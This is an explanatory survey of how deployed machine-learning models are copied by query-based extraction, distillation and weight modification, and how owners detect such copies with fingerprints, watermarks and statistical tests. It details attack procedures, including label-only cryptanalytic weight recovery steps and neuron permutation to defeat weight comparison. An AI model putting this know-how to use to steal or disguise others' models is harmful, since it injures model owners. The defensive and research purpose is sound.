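# Copying of deployed machine-learning models by extraction and distillation, and how owners can detect it

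## What counts as a copy of a model

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that a computer has adjusted step by step on example data. Good weights are expensive because the owner pays for data, hardware and specialists, but copying the model costs far less. A rival can send the model questions and train a new model on the answers, or obtain the weights and alter them slightly. Ownership testing aims to distinguish such copies from models built for the same task without copying. Most of the experiments so far have used image classifiers.

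In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of building their language models on billions of tokens (word fragments) of output from American ones, in the joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that new defences have cut the data such campaigns collect from the company's Claude models by around 90 to 99%. That reduction doesn't show which existing models learned from data collected earlier.

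### What a classifier computes

A classifier that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and trucks receives each photograph as a long list of pixel values. Its weights turn that list into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all three.

| Class | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
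|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.705 |
| dog | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.259 |
| truck | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.035 |

If a classifier assigns a photograph probabilities for "cat", "dog" and "truck", and "cat" has the highest, the predicted class is "cat". That class is the hard label, and the three probabilities together are the soft label. The hard label omits much of the information in the soft label, such as the fact that this photograph scored far higher for "dog" than for "truck".

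Two models can match on hard labels without matching on probabilities, and the reverse. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two classes. Outputs of 0.49/0.51 and 0.51/0.49 are almost the same but produce opposite labels, while outputs of 0.99/0.01 and 0.51/0.49 are far apart but produce the same label. Fidelity, the usual measure of a match on labels, is how often a copy gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. Accuracy compares answers with the truth instead.

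Training starts from random weights. For each labelled photograph, the computer calculates a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave the correct class. If the photograph above shows a cat, the loss is 0.35. If it shows a truck, the loss is 3.35. The computer adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Because the starting weights are random, two runs of the same recipe on the same data end with different weights.

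A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. If a model gives an image a logit of 2.0 for "cat" and 1.0 for "dog", a change to the pixels that lowers the cat logit by 0.6 and raises the dog logit by 0.6 makes the scores 1.4 and 1.6, and the label flips. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly on purpose so that the model gets it wrong. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the attacker as searching for a change that makes a chosen wrong label likely, with a penalty that keeps the change small. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image built to fool one model fools others too. This matters for ownership tests because many of them use adversarial examples.

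What someone can do with a model depends on their access to it. White-box access lets them read the weights, while black-box access lets them only send inputs and read outputs. In *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Model and Dataset Intelligence*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2024) match these to two ways of selling a model. A company can give buyers the whole model, which they can then copy directly, or it can keep the model on its own servers and sell queries, in which case customers can still build an imitation from the answers. Some black-box services return only the hard label, while others return the top few classes, all the probabilities or even the logits.

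Owners can read their own model's weights, but they can usually examine a suspect model only through its public interface. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* that white-box access to a suspect model is hard to get and usually requires help from enforcement agencies. Much of the research therefore goes into tests that need only queries.

### Two routes to a copy

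The source model is the owner's original. A copy, which papers also call a "surrogate" or "stolen model", is any model derived from it. An independent model, called a "reference model" in some papers, is one trained for the same task without access to the source. The suspect model is the one whose origin is in question. Sun and colleagues count a model as individually trained if it differs in at least one of its starting weights, training settings, structure or training data. Even a second model with the same design and the same public data is therefore independent, provided its maker had no access to the source.

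Models are copied in two ways, which Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, call model modification and model extraction. In modification, the copier has the weights and changes them. Fine-tuning continues the training on new data, pruning sets some weights to zero, quantization stores them with fewer digits, and merging combines them with the weights of another model. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (2026) covers modification when it defines a derived model as one that results from a transformation of the source, such as fine-tuning, quantization or merging. Because the copy begins as the source model, it keeps most of the source's behaviour unless the copier works to remove it.

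An extracted copy shares no weights with the source. The copier sends inputs to the source, records the answers and trains a new network on them, often one with a different design. This is a hostile use of knowledge distillation, the technique of training a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Lukas and colleagues explain why the copy should still carry some trace of the source. An independent model learns to match the true labels, while an extracted copy learns to match the source's labels, which are sometimes wrong. If the source labels a certain cat as a dog, the copy learns to do the same.

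A model can be legitimately derived from another. Distillation is a standard method, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that the leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. A test can at most show that one model comes from another. Whether its maker had permission is a matter for contracts and courts.

Lukas and colleagues tested copiers who already had the true labels for up to 80% of their data and used the source model's answers for the rest. The larger the share of true labels, the less the copies resembled the source on the owner's test inputs. These models are still copies by the definition above, but weaker ones, and a yes-or-no test has to set a cutoff.

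### Why similarity alone proves nothing

When a suspect model gives the same answers as the source on most images, some of that agreement is expected because both models are accurate. If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are unrelated, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of images and both are wrong on another 1%.

Different models often make errors on the same inputs. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared all 2,145 pairs of 66 classifiers for ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. If the models' errors were unrelated, two models would both be right or both be wrong on an average of 62% of the images. The actual average was 85%. All 66 models misclassified the same 4.7% of the images. With unrelated errors and an average error rate of about 24%, there would almost certainly be no image that every model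 missed.

Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues used in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), corrects the agreement between two models for chance. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Models that agree only as often as chance predicts score 0, and models that always agree score 1. The two averages from the ImageNet study give a score of (0.85 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.6, for models that nobody suspects of being copies. *Beyond accuracy* also reports that consistency between networks of different design families was generally very high, though somewhat lower than within a family.

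Both right-or-wrong measures miss whether two models give the same wrong answer. Such agreement is better evidence of copying, but for language models it falls far short of proof. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one leaderboard of 71 models, the pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, it was 42% against 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

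When two language models both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, which is not enough to fairly accuse a competitor of copying. Some pairs agree far more often. Two Llama models from Meta, one that handles images and the language-only model it was based on, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting them. That figure is hard to explain without some common ancestry.

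Picking comparison models from another family doesn't solve the problem either. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of language models judge the same statements and measured how often both accepted a false one. With error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between the errors, the shared error rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

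With error rates of 10% and 5%, the shared error is 0.5% if the errors are unrelated and can be at most 5%. At a correlation of 0.26, the value measured across families with one method of reading the models' internal activations, the formula gives 2.2%, more than four times the unrelated figure. Within families the correlation was 0.36. The shared error differed little, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, and with another reading method the order was reversed.

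Independently trained models can also share a source model's mistakes on adversarial examples. Lukas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, to build adversarial examples designed so that only copies would repeat the source's mistake. At one setting, independent models still gave the source's wrong answer more than half the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Part of the reason is that models tend to confuse similar classes. A model that misclassifies a cat will usually label it a dog and hardly ever a truck, so in practice it has two likely answers instead of ten. Models trained on the same data also tended to share weaknesses, and independent models trained on a different image collection matched the source much less.

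So the useful comparison is between the suspect and a set of independent models, on inputs where the independent ones go their own way.

### What an ownership test has to do

Owners have two main ways to get such inputs. A watermark is a secret signal that the owner puts into the model or its outputs and reads back with a key. One common kind teaches the model a trigger set, which is a set of secret inputs with deliberately odd labels, such as photographs of trucks marked "cat". A fingerprint is identifying behaviour that the owner finds in the finished model without changing it. *Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) says a fingerprint should be effective, robust, unique and efficient. The list below adds two more requirements, from the surveys and from Liu and colleagues, and applies to any ownership test.

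- It catches copies, including extracted ones that share no weights with the source.
- It clears independent models, including those trained on the same public data.
- It survives removal attacks, meaning changes that make the test fail while the copy stays useful. The last condition matters. Lukas and colleagues count a removal on CIFAR-10 only if the copy keeps at least 85.55% accuracy, against 89.3% for the source.
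- It leaves the source model as accurate as it was. Fingerprints meet this automatically, and watermarks have to earn it.
- It resists a dishonest accuser who prepares the evidence so that honest models fail. Liu and colleagues argue that this counts for as much as resisting a dishonest suspect.
- It needs few queries, so that the suspect's operator doesn't notice the test and block it. Published fingerprints range from about 100 queries to 128,000.

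A stricter threshold for calling a model a copy reduces false accusations but misses more copies, as *LiteGuard* (2026), a paper on fingerprinting, points out. The paper also warns that a wrong accusation can lead to mistaken legal claims and damaged reputations, and it treats a match as preliminary evidence.

### Reading the score

Most tests produce a match rate, the share of test inputs on which the suspect model gives the answer that the owner's key predicts. If the owner of a ten-class model has ten secret images and the suspect gives the predicted answer on five, the match rate is 50%. Whether that is high enough to suggest copying depends on how often an independently trained model would give the same answers.

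The p-value is the probability of a score at least this high if the suspect is independent. If an independent model hits each predicted answer one time in ten, the chance of five or more hits out of ten is 0.0016, or about one in 600, so five hits would suggest copying. But if independent models hit half the time, as they roughly did in the CIFAR-10 experiment above, the chance is 0.62, and the same score is not evidence of copying. Both calculations assume that a hit on one image doesn't change the chance of a hit on another, which is doubtful for similar images.

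A small p-value is therefore reliable only if it rests on a good estimate of how models that are not copies behave. It is also not the probability that the suspect model is not a copy. Some current protocols require very small values. For example, *Membership is Ownership* (2026), which covers image-generating models, accepts a claim only if the p-value is one in a million or less.

A false positive is an independent model that the test wrongly flags as a copy. If a test flags 10 of 200 independent models, its false positive rate is 5%. That rate may be tolerable when testing a single suspect model with other evidence against it, but it causes problems when an owner screens many models. Suppose 10 of 1,000 screened models are copies and the test catches 9 of them. It will also flag about 50 of the 990 independent models, so only about 15% of the flagged models will be copies.

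Godinot and colleagues report the share of copies that each fingerprinting test catches while its false positive rate stays below 5%. With 100 queries, all six tests they compared caught every fine-tuned copy. Among copies trained on the source model's hard labels, the best test caught 59% and the worst caught 7%. A claim that a test "detects stolen models" is therefore not very informative unless it specifies the kind of copy.

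ROC AUC summarizes a test without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random copy scores higher than a random independent model, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. If three copies score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and three independent models score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, the copy scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairings, and the ROC AUC is 0.89. A high ROC AUC can still hide missed copies. Here, any threshold high enough to avoid flagging an independent model, such as 0.7, misses the copy that scored 0.5. Lukas and colleagues report a ROC AUC of 1.0 for their own fingerprint on freshly trained CIFAR-10 copies and 0.63 for an earlier method, IPGuard, whose chosen inputs fooled copies 17.6% of the time and independent models 16.3%.

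## Copying a classifier through its answers

A copier who can only send queries to the source model usually trains a new network on the model's answers. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) reviews more than 100 papers on model stealing and defences against it, and the vast majority of the attacks work this way. In a smaller group of attacks, the copier calculates the source model's weights from its answers instead of training a new network.

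### From queries to a copy

To copy the classifier of cats, dogs and trucks, the copier first needs images. Photographs similar to the source's training data work best, but the owner usually keeps that data private, so the copier may have to use an unrelated public collection, images generated by a program, or random pixels. The copier sends each image to the source and trains the copy as usual, with the source's answers in place of the true labels. Finally, the copier checks how closely the copy matches the source.

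A copy's accuracy and its fidelity to the source can differ widely. Suppose the source is right on 90% of test images and the copy on 88%. If the copy repeats all of the source's mistakes and adds a few of its own, fidelity is 98%. If the two are never wrong on the same image, it is 78%. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, Jagielski and colleagues were the first to sort extraction attacks by these two aims, in 2020. Accuracy matters to someone who wants a free replacement for a paid service, while someone who wants to practise on the copy, for example to learn how to get spam past a filter, needs fidelity.

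Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) measured it on both held-out data and random points from the whole input space. One of their copies of a small neural network matched the source's label on 98.2% of the held-out data but only 94.3% of the random points.

### The distillation loss

Many copiers borrow their training method from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who wanted to transfer what a large network had learned to one small enough to deploy cheaply. They divide every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax function. A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities. If the source's logits are v and the copy's are z, the softened probabilities are

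p_i = exp(v_i / T) / Σ_j exp(v_j / T) for the source, and

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T) for the copy.

The loss for one input is

(1 − λ) · T² · (−Σ_i p_i ln q_i) + λ · (−ln q*_c),

where q*_c is the probability that the copy gives the correct class c at temperature 1. The part with p and q pulls the copy's probabilities towards the source's. The part with q* is the ordinary cross-entropy with the true label, and a copier who has no true labels sets λ to 0. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a much lower weight on the true labels. They included the factor T² because the adjustments that come from the soft labels shrink roughly in proportion to 1/T², and without it a change of temperature would upset the balance between the two parts.

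The cat photograph with logits 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0 shows the effect of the temperature.

| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2.0 | 0.705 | 0.547 |
| dog | 1.0 | 0.259 | 0.331 |
| truck | −1.0 | 0.035 | 0.122 |

Now compare two possible copies. Copy A has exactly the source's logits, while copy B has swapped dog and truck.

| | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
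| Logits for cat, dog, truck | 2.0, 1.0, −1.0 | 2.0, −1.0, 1.0 |
| Hard label | cat | cat |
| Loss on the hard label "cat" | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Cross-entropy with the source's soft label, T = 2 | 0.95 | 1.16 |
| Full loss, T = 2 and λ = 0.1 | 3.47 | 4.22 |

Training on the hard label gives no reason to prefer copy A, even though copy B finds this cat more like a truck than a dog. The soft label does separate them. (Copy A's loss isn't zero because cross-entropy with a soft label never reaches zero, so only the difference between the copies matters.)

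Temperature matters most when the source is very confident. *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015) gives a three-class example in which the two unlikely classes have probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01, a gap too small to teach a student much. At a temperature of 3 they become 0.22 and 0.14. A copier can apply a temperature without the logits, because the logarithm of each probability equals the logit minus a constant that is the same for every class, and subtracting that constant doesn't change the softmax output. A copier who receives 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035 can take logarithms, halve them and apply softmax to recover the T = 2 column, apart from rounding.

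Hinton and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained only on the true labels, and 74 when also trained to match the large network's soft labels at a temperature of 20. The comparison is somewhat biased towards soft labels, because the network with 146 errors had no protection against overfitting and the large one did.

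In a second experiment, they removed every 3 from the student's training images, and the student still recognized 87% of the 3s in the test set. It recognized 98.6% after they raised its built-in tendency to answer "3", although they used the test results to choose the size of that increase. The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits. Someone copying a classifier can likewise learn about classes for which they have no images.

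### Solving for the weights

With the simplest classifiers, a copier can calculate the weights directly. Logistic regression sorts inputs into two classes. It multiplies each of the d numbers in the input by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and turns the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

Anyone who sees p can undo the last step, because ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b. Each query therefore gives one linear equation with d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and the bias. As Tramèr and colleagues point out, d + 1 queries are enough, as long as no equation repeats information from the others. When d is 2, this means that the three inputs must not lie on one line. Here is the calculation for a model with two weights:

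| Input | Answer p | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

The bias is 0.5 and the weights are 2 and −1. The copier now has the model itself, regardless of how many records the owner used to train it.

Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic regressions trained on several public data sets by querying them. Each copy took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and gave the same label as its source on every input tested. They estimated the cost at under $0.10 on Google's prediction service, which then charged at least $0.50 per 1,000 queries. They also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's live service, where they copied a digit classifier exactly with 650 queries in 70 seconds.

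With more than two classes, the equations are no longer linear, so the copier searches for weights that reproduce the answers. In practice, this is the same as training a copy on soft labels. For a softmax model with 530 unknowns, 530 queries gave a copy that agreed with the source on all tested inputs. A neural network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons had 2,225 unknowns and took 11,125 queries to reach 99.96% agreement on held-out data. The search can also find weights that fit the answers but differ from the source's.

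These attacks relied on precise probabilities. With only hard labels, Tramèr and colleagues still built copies that matched the original model on more than 99% of the input space, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

### Exact recovery of deeper networks

Larger networks have many layers of neurons. Each neuron calculates a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, and in many networks a function called ReLU passes the result on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. As long as no neuron switches between zero and positive output, the whole network is one linear formula. When a neuron switches, the slope of the network's output changes abruptly.

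A copier who sees logits can move an input along a straight line, look for a jump in the slope of the logits, and conclude that some neuron's sum is exactly zero there. Enough of these points determine the neuron's weights, except for their overall scale and sign. The next layer can compensate for a wrong scale, but the copier still needs the sign because it determines on which side of the zero point the neuron is active. Once the copier knows one layer, they can calculate its outputs and start on the next.

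*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) treats the weights as a secret key and the queries as an attack on a cipher. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) reports that this approach recovered 100,480 parameters of a network with one hidden layer in about 3 million queries. In deeper networks, finding the signs of the weights took exponential time, so the work could double with each extra neuron. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) reduced this to polynomial time, which grows only as a power of the network's size, and reported a 30-minute attack on a CIFAR-10 network with about 1.2 million parameters. *Beyond Slow Signs* objects that those experiments covered only the sign step. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) then found that the standard method couldn't recover weights beyond the third hidden layer, and proposed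 fixes. Rounding errors remained the main obstacle to a complete attack.

All of this work assumed that the copier sees logits, which few services return. An earlier attack that used only labels, *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024), needed exponential computation and managed only tiny networks. In 2025, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, presented the first polynomial-time method for labels alone. It works from the shape of the decision boundary:

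1. Take two inputs with different labels and keep halving the distance between them until a point on the boundary is located very precisely.
2. Move along the boundary, which is flat until some neuron switches, and stop where it bends.
3. Measure the direction of the flat pieces on either side of the bend. The line or surface where they meet belongs to the set of inputs at which that neuron switches.
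4. Find another bend that the same neuron causes. The two together usually fix its weights, up to scale and sign.
5. Find the sign by measuring how far the boundary runs on each side before a neuron in a later layer bends it again. The distance tends to be shorter on the side where the neuron is active, so the copier takes a majority vote over many bends.

The copier needs to see only the labels, but must know how many layers the network has and how many neurons are in each, and must be able to submit any input, including ones that look nothing like an image. The method also requires that the network consist only of fully connected ReLU layers and run in sufficiently precise arithmetic.

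Carlini and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 935,370 parameters. Its accuracy was only 52%, about what this simple design can achieve. The researchers took shortcuts that a real copier couldn't. When attacking each layer, they assumed they had already recovered the earlier layers perfectly. They calculated the boundary's slope from the network's formulas instead of estimating it through queries. They also left out the time needed to work out which bends belong to the same neuron, which they said would take weeks if done naively. The experiment therefore supports the individual steps, but the researchers didn't copy the classifier through a public interface.

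Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that some neurons in trained networks are on for almost every input. The copier rarely or never sees such a neuron switch off, and the number of queries needed to observe a switch can grow exponentially with the network's depth. They propose inferring the missing weights from neurons in the next layer.

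*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) reports the first complete label-only attack on trained deep ReLU networks without access to their internals. The attack copied digit and clothing classifiers with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The copies gave the same label as the source on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 test inputs, but those inputs were random noise, not pictures of digits or clothes. The attack took about 5.3 billion queries for each four-layer network and about 106 billion for each six-layer one. At Google's 2016 price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, copying a four-layer network of about 13,500 parameters would cost about $2.7 million.

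Researchers are still making these attacks more efficient and extending them to more kinds of network. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, replace the slow step of grouping bends by neuron, and Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) extend the attacks to the convolutional designs common in image recognition. Rounding the outputs doesn't generally stop such attacks, according to *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026). Low-precision arithmetic inside the network is a bigger obstacle. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) describes the polynomial-time attacks as typically needing 64-bit numbers, and rules them out for its own larger convolutional networks, which use 16-bit numbers.

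An exactly recovered copy would be easier for an owner to detect because it behaves like stolen weights. But exact recovery is usually impractical for a large network, so a copier has to train a copy, which reproduces the source only partly.

### Copying with borrowed or invented images

Training a copy takes far fewer queries than recovering a model exactly because the copy only has to work on the inputs its user cares about. Knockoff Nets, a 2019 paper by Orekondy and colleagues, described an early attack that did not need the source model's training data. The attack copied classifiers of bird species, indoor scenes and everyday objects by sending them pictures from ImageNet and training on the answers. Many of the pictures show nothing that the source was built to recognize, but the source still classifies them, and its answers give some information about where its decision boundaries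 lie.

Truong and colleagues' data-free extraction attack (2021) used no real images. They trained a generator network to produce images on which the copy and the source disagreed as much as possible, while the copy was trained to match the source on them. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023), Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues used 20 million queries to run the attack on CIFAR-10, a data set of only 60,000 images. They estimate that a random image has about a one in ten million chance of looking like real data to a CIFAR-10 classifier, which helps explain why an attack without real images needs so many queries.

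Shafran and colleagues also measured how much these kinds of queries help a copier who already has some of the source's training images. Extra queries improved the copy's performance by up to 50% when the copier had 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, but by at most 1.4% when the copier had half of it.

### Does copying save money?

Those results led Shafran and colleagues to argue that research often exaggerates the threat of extraction, because the copier's costs are comparable to the owner's. A copier with good data gets little from the source model except labels, which can be bought elsewhere.

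They tested copiers who had a random subset of the source model's training images without the labels, and who queried the source to label them. Besides CIFAR-10, they used MNLI, a language task in which a model judges how two sentences relate.

| Training data available to the copier | CIFAR-10 accuracy | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| 50% | 92.09% | 81.94% |
| Source model | 95.54% | 83.64% |

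They then trained copies on the source's soft labels, on its hard labels and on the true labels. The copies reached nearly the same accuracy and learned at about the same speed. This seems to conflict with the MNIST results, probably because the data differ. In the experiments of Shafran and colleagues, soft labels did help when the copier had few real images and its other queries looked very different from the source's data. The MNIST student that had never seen a 3 was in a similar position, since soft labels had to make up for its missing images.

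In another test, the source model was altered to give consistent but false answers to inputs it was unsure about. Copies that depended on unrelated or invented images got much worse, sometimes worse than copies trained on the few real images alone. The effect was weaker for some of the language queries, which were closer to the real task.

Their cost example compares extraction with human labelling. At $0.04 a label, Amazon would label all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images for $2,400. Data-free extraction with 20 million queries is cheaper only if each query costs less than $0.00012. At Google's 2016 price, the queries would cost $10,000. If the copier sends only 3,000 real images, extraction is cheaper than labelling the whole set as long as each query costs less than $0.80. However, that comparison favours the copier because it ignores accuracy. Even with twice as many images, the copy was 16 percentage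 points less accurate than the source.

The argument is convincing for ordinary photographs, which are almost free to collect and cheap to label. Shafran and colleagues accept that it is weaker for medical data, where the source may be the cheapest place to get a label. They also left out attacks that aim for high fidelity, so the argument applies only to copiers who want accuracy. A copier can't learn the source's mistakes from true labels, so someone who wants to attack the source still has a reason to copy it.

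Asokan took the opposite view in the 2025 slides *Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses*, arguing that a thief avoids the costs of gathering and labelling data, finding the expertise to choose a training method, and training the model. The slides don't rebut the cost example. A copier who trains a new network still pays for that training, and the experiments above suggest that a good copy often needs good data too. The point about expertise is stronger, because the cost example leaves expertise out. Copying may be more worthwhile for language models, because each answer can be pages of worked text that would be expensive to commission from a person. If, as US agencies allege, companies collected billions of tokens from American models, those companies probably thought the answers were worth having.

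## Copies made from the weights

Someone who has the source model's weights already has a working copy, so they don't need to query the model or train a replacement. A copier can get the weights from an open release, an insider's leak or a commercial licence (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025, *SELF*). Openly released weights usually carry a licence too, which a user can breach by, for example, removing a required credit. The copier then changes the weights to adapt the model or disguise its origin.

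### Fine-tuning

The last layer of an image classifier turns the earlier layers' features into one logit per class. The four standard forms of fine-tuning differ in which layers the copier updates and whether the copier first resets the last layer to random numbers.

| | Only the last layer changes | All layers change |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer keeps its weights | fine-tune last layer | fine-tune all layers |
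| Last layer starts again from random weights | retrain last layer | retrain all layers |

A copier who wants new classes, such as buses and vans, has to replace the last layer, because the old one has no logits for them.

Fine-tuning only the last layer of a copied model leaves the earlier layers exactly as the owner trained them. If all layers are fine-tuned, training starts from weights that already work, so the loss is low and the adjustments are small. Even the form called "retrain all layers" resets only the last layer, which can be retrained quickly using the features the earlier layers produce.

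### Pruning and quantization

Magnitude pruning sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero. Suppose the last layer of the classifier of cats, dogs and trucks has 12 weights, and the earlier layers turn the cat photograph into the features 2, 1, 1 and 1. Each class's logit is the sum of the features, each multiplied by that class's weight for it. The copier prunes half of the weights, here those between −0.1 and 0.1.

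| Class | Original weights | Pruned weights | Weights stored in 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.90, 0.30, −0.04, −0.06 | 0.90, 0.30, 0, 0 | 0.90, 0.26, 0, 0 |
| dog | 0.05, 0.70, 0.23, −0.03 | 0, 0.70, 0.23, 0 | 0, 0.64, 0.26, 0 |
| truck | −0.60, −0.02, 0.08, 0.14 | −0.60, 0, 0, 0.14 | −0.64, 0, 0.13, 0.13 |

Quantization, shown in the last column, rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of 0.90/7, or about 0.129. The computer then needs to store only this step size and, for each weight, a whole number from −7 to 7.

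| | Original | Pruned | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits for cat, dog, truck | 2.00, 1.00, −1.00 | 2.10, 0.93, −1.06 | 2.06, 0.90, −1.03 |
| Probability of "cat" | 0.705 | 0.739 | 0.735 |

Pruning a copied model's weights and rounding the rest usually leaves its predicted label unchanged. The pruned weights contributed little to the logits, and some of their contributions cancelled out. Rounding errors are also small and go in both directions. The label changes only if the combined errors exceed the gap between the top two logits.

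Heavy pruning damages a model. When Zhang and colleagues removed whole rows and columns from the weight matrices of Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta, at a pruning ratio of 0.25, the model predicted text worse than a much older type of network. Milder changes can weaken a watermark or fingerprint while the model stays useful.

### Comparing the weights directly

The simplest way to check whether a suspect model was derived from a source model is to subtract each of its weights from the matching source weight and add up the sizes of the differences. For the pruned layer above, the total is 0.28, or 9% of the original weights' combined size of 3.15. For two independent layers whose weights follow the same bell curve, the total would be about 141%.

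Comparing weights directly works well after light fine-tuning but can fail after heavier changes. HuRef, a 2024 fingerprinting method for language models, includes a score for how closely two models' weights point in the same direction when each model is treated as one long list of numbers. Zhang and colleagues cite scores of 0.998 for a version of Llama 2 trained on 5 million further tokens, 0.01 for Code Llama, which was trained on 500 billion further tokens, and zero for versions of Llama 2 with whole rows and columns of weights removed.

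A copier can also defeat direct comparison of the weights without changing the model's behaviour. One example is a small network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. The first neuron has weights 1 and 2, the second has 3 and −1, and the output multiplies the neurons' results by 4 and 5.

| | Original | Neurons swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the two neurons | (1, 2) and (3, −1) | (3, −1) and (1, 2) |
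| Output weights | 4, 5 | 5, 4 |
| Output for the input (1, 1) | 4 × 3 + 5 × 2 = 22 | 5 × 2 + 4 × 3 = 22 |

Swapping the neurons gives a network with the same output for every input, but its weights differ from the original's by a total of 12, out of a combined size of 16. A layer with ten neurons can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways without changing the output.

### Measures that ignore the order

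One remedy is to match the neurons before comparing them. *AWM*, a weight-based method for language models, does this by solving a linear assignment problem, which means finding the way to pair the items of two lists that gives the best total match.

Another remedy is to compare quantities that don't depend on the order. Multiplying the output weights by the neurons' weights gives 4 × (1, 2) + 5 × (3, −1) = (19, 3) for the original network, and the swapped network gives (19, 3) as well. A more general measure is linear CKA, which *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) uses to compare fingerprints of language models:

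CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

X and Y are tables of numbers from the two models, with each column shifted to average zero. ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Reordering the columns rearranges the entries of the products without changing their squares, so the score stays the same.

SELF, the method of Zhang and colleagues, combines matrix products with order-free measures. It works on attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each token draws on the others. Two weight matrices in each attention layer, the query matrix Q and the key matrix K, set these amounts. A copier can reorder the rows of both matrices with a permutation P. They can also multiply Q by any invertible matrix C, as long as they multiply K by the transposed inverse, C⁻ᵀ. With matching changes elsewhere in the model, the answers stay the same. But two products of the altered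 matrices simplify:

(PQC)(PKC⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = P(QKᵀ)Pᵀ, and

(PQC)ᵀ(PKC⁻ᵀ) = Cᵀ(QᵀK)C⁻ᵀ.

C cancels in the first product, and the remaining reordering doesn't change the singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions. P cancels in the second, leaving a change of coordinates. This preserves the eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix scales vectors that it keeps on the same line. SELF takes the 256 largest singular values and eigenvalues from each of the first eight layers, rescales them, and adds up the differences between the two models. SELF treats a total below 24 as a sign of copying.

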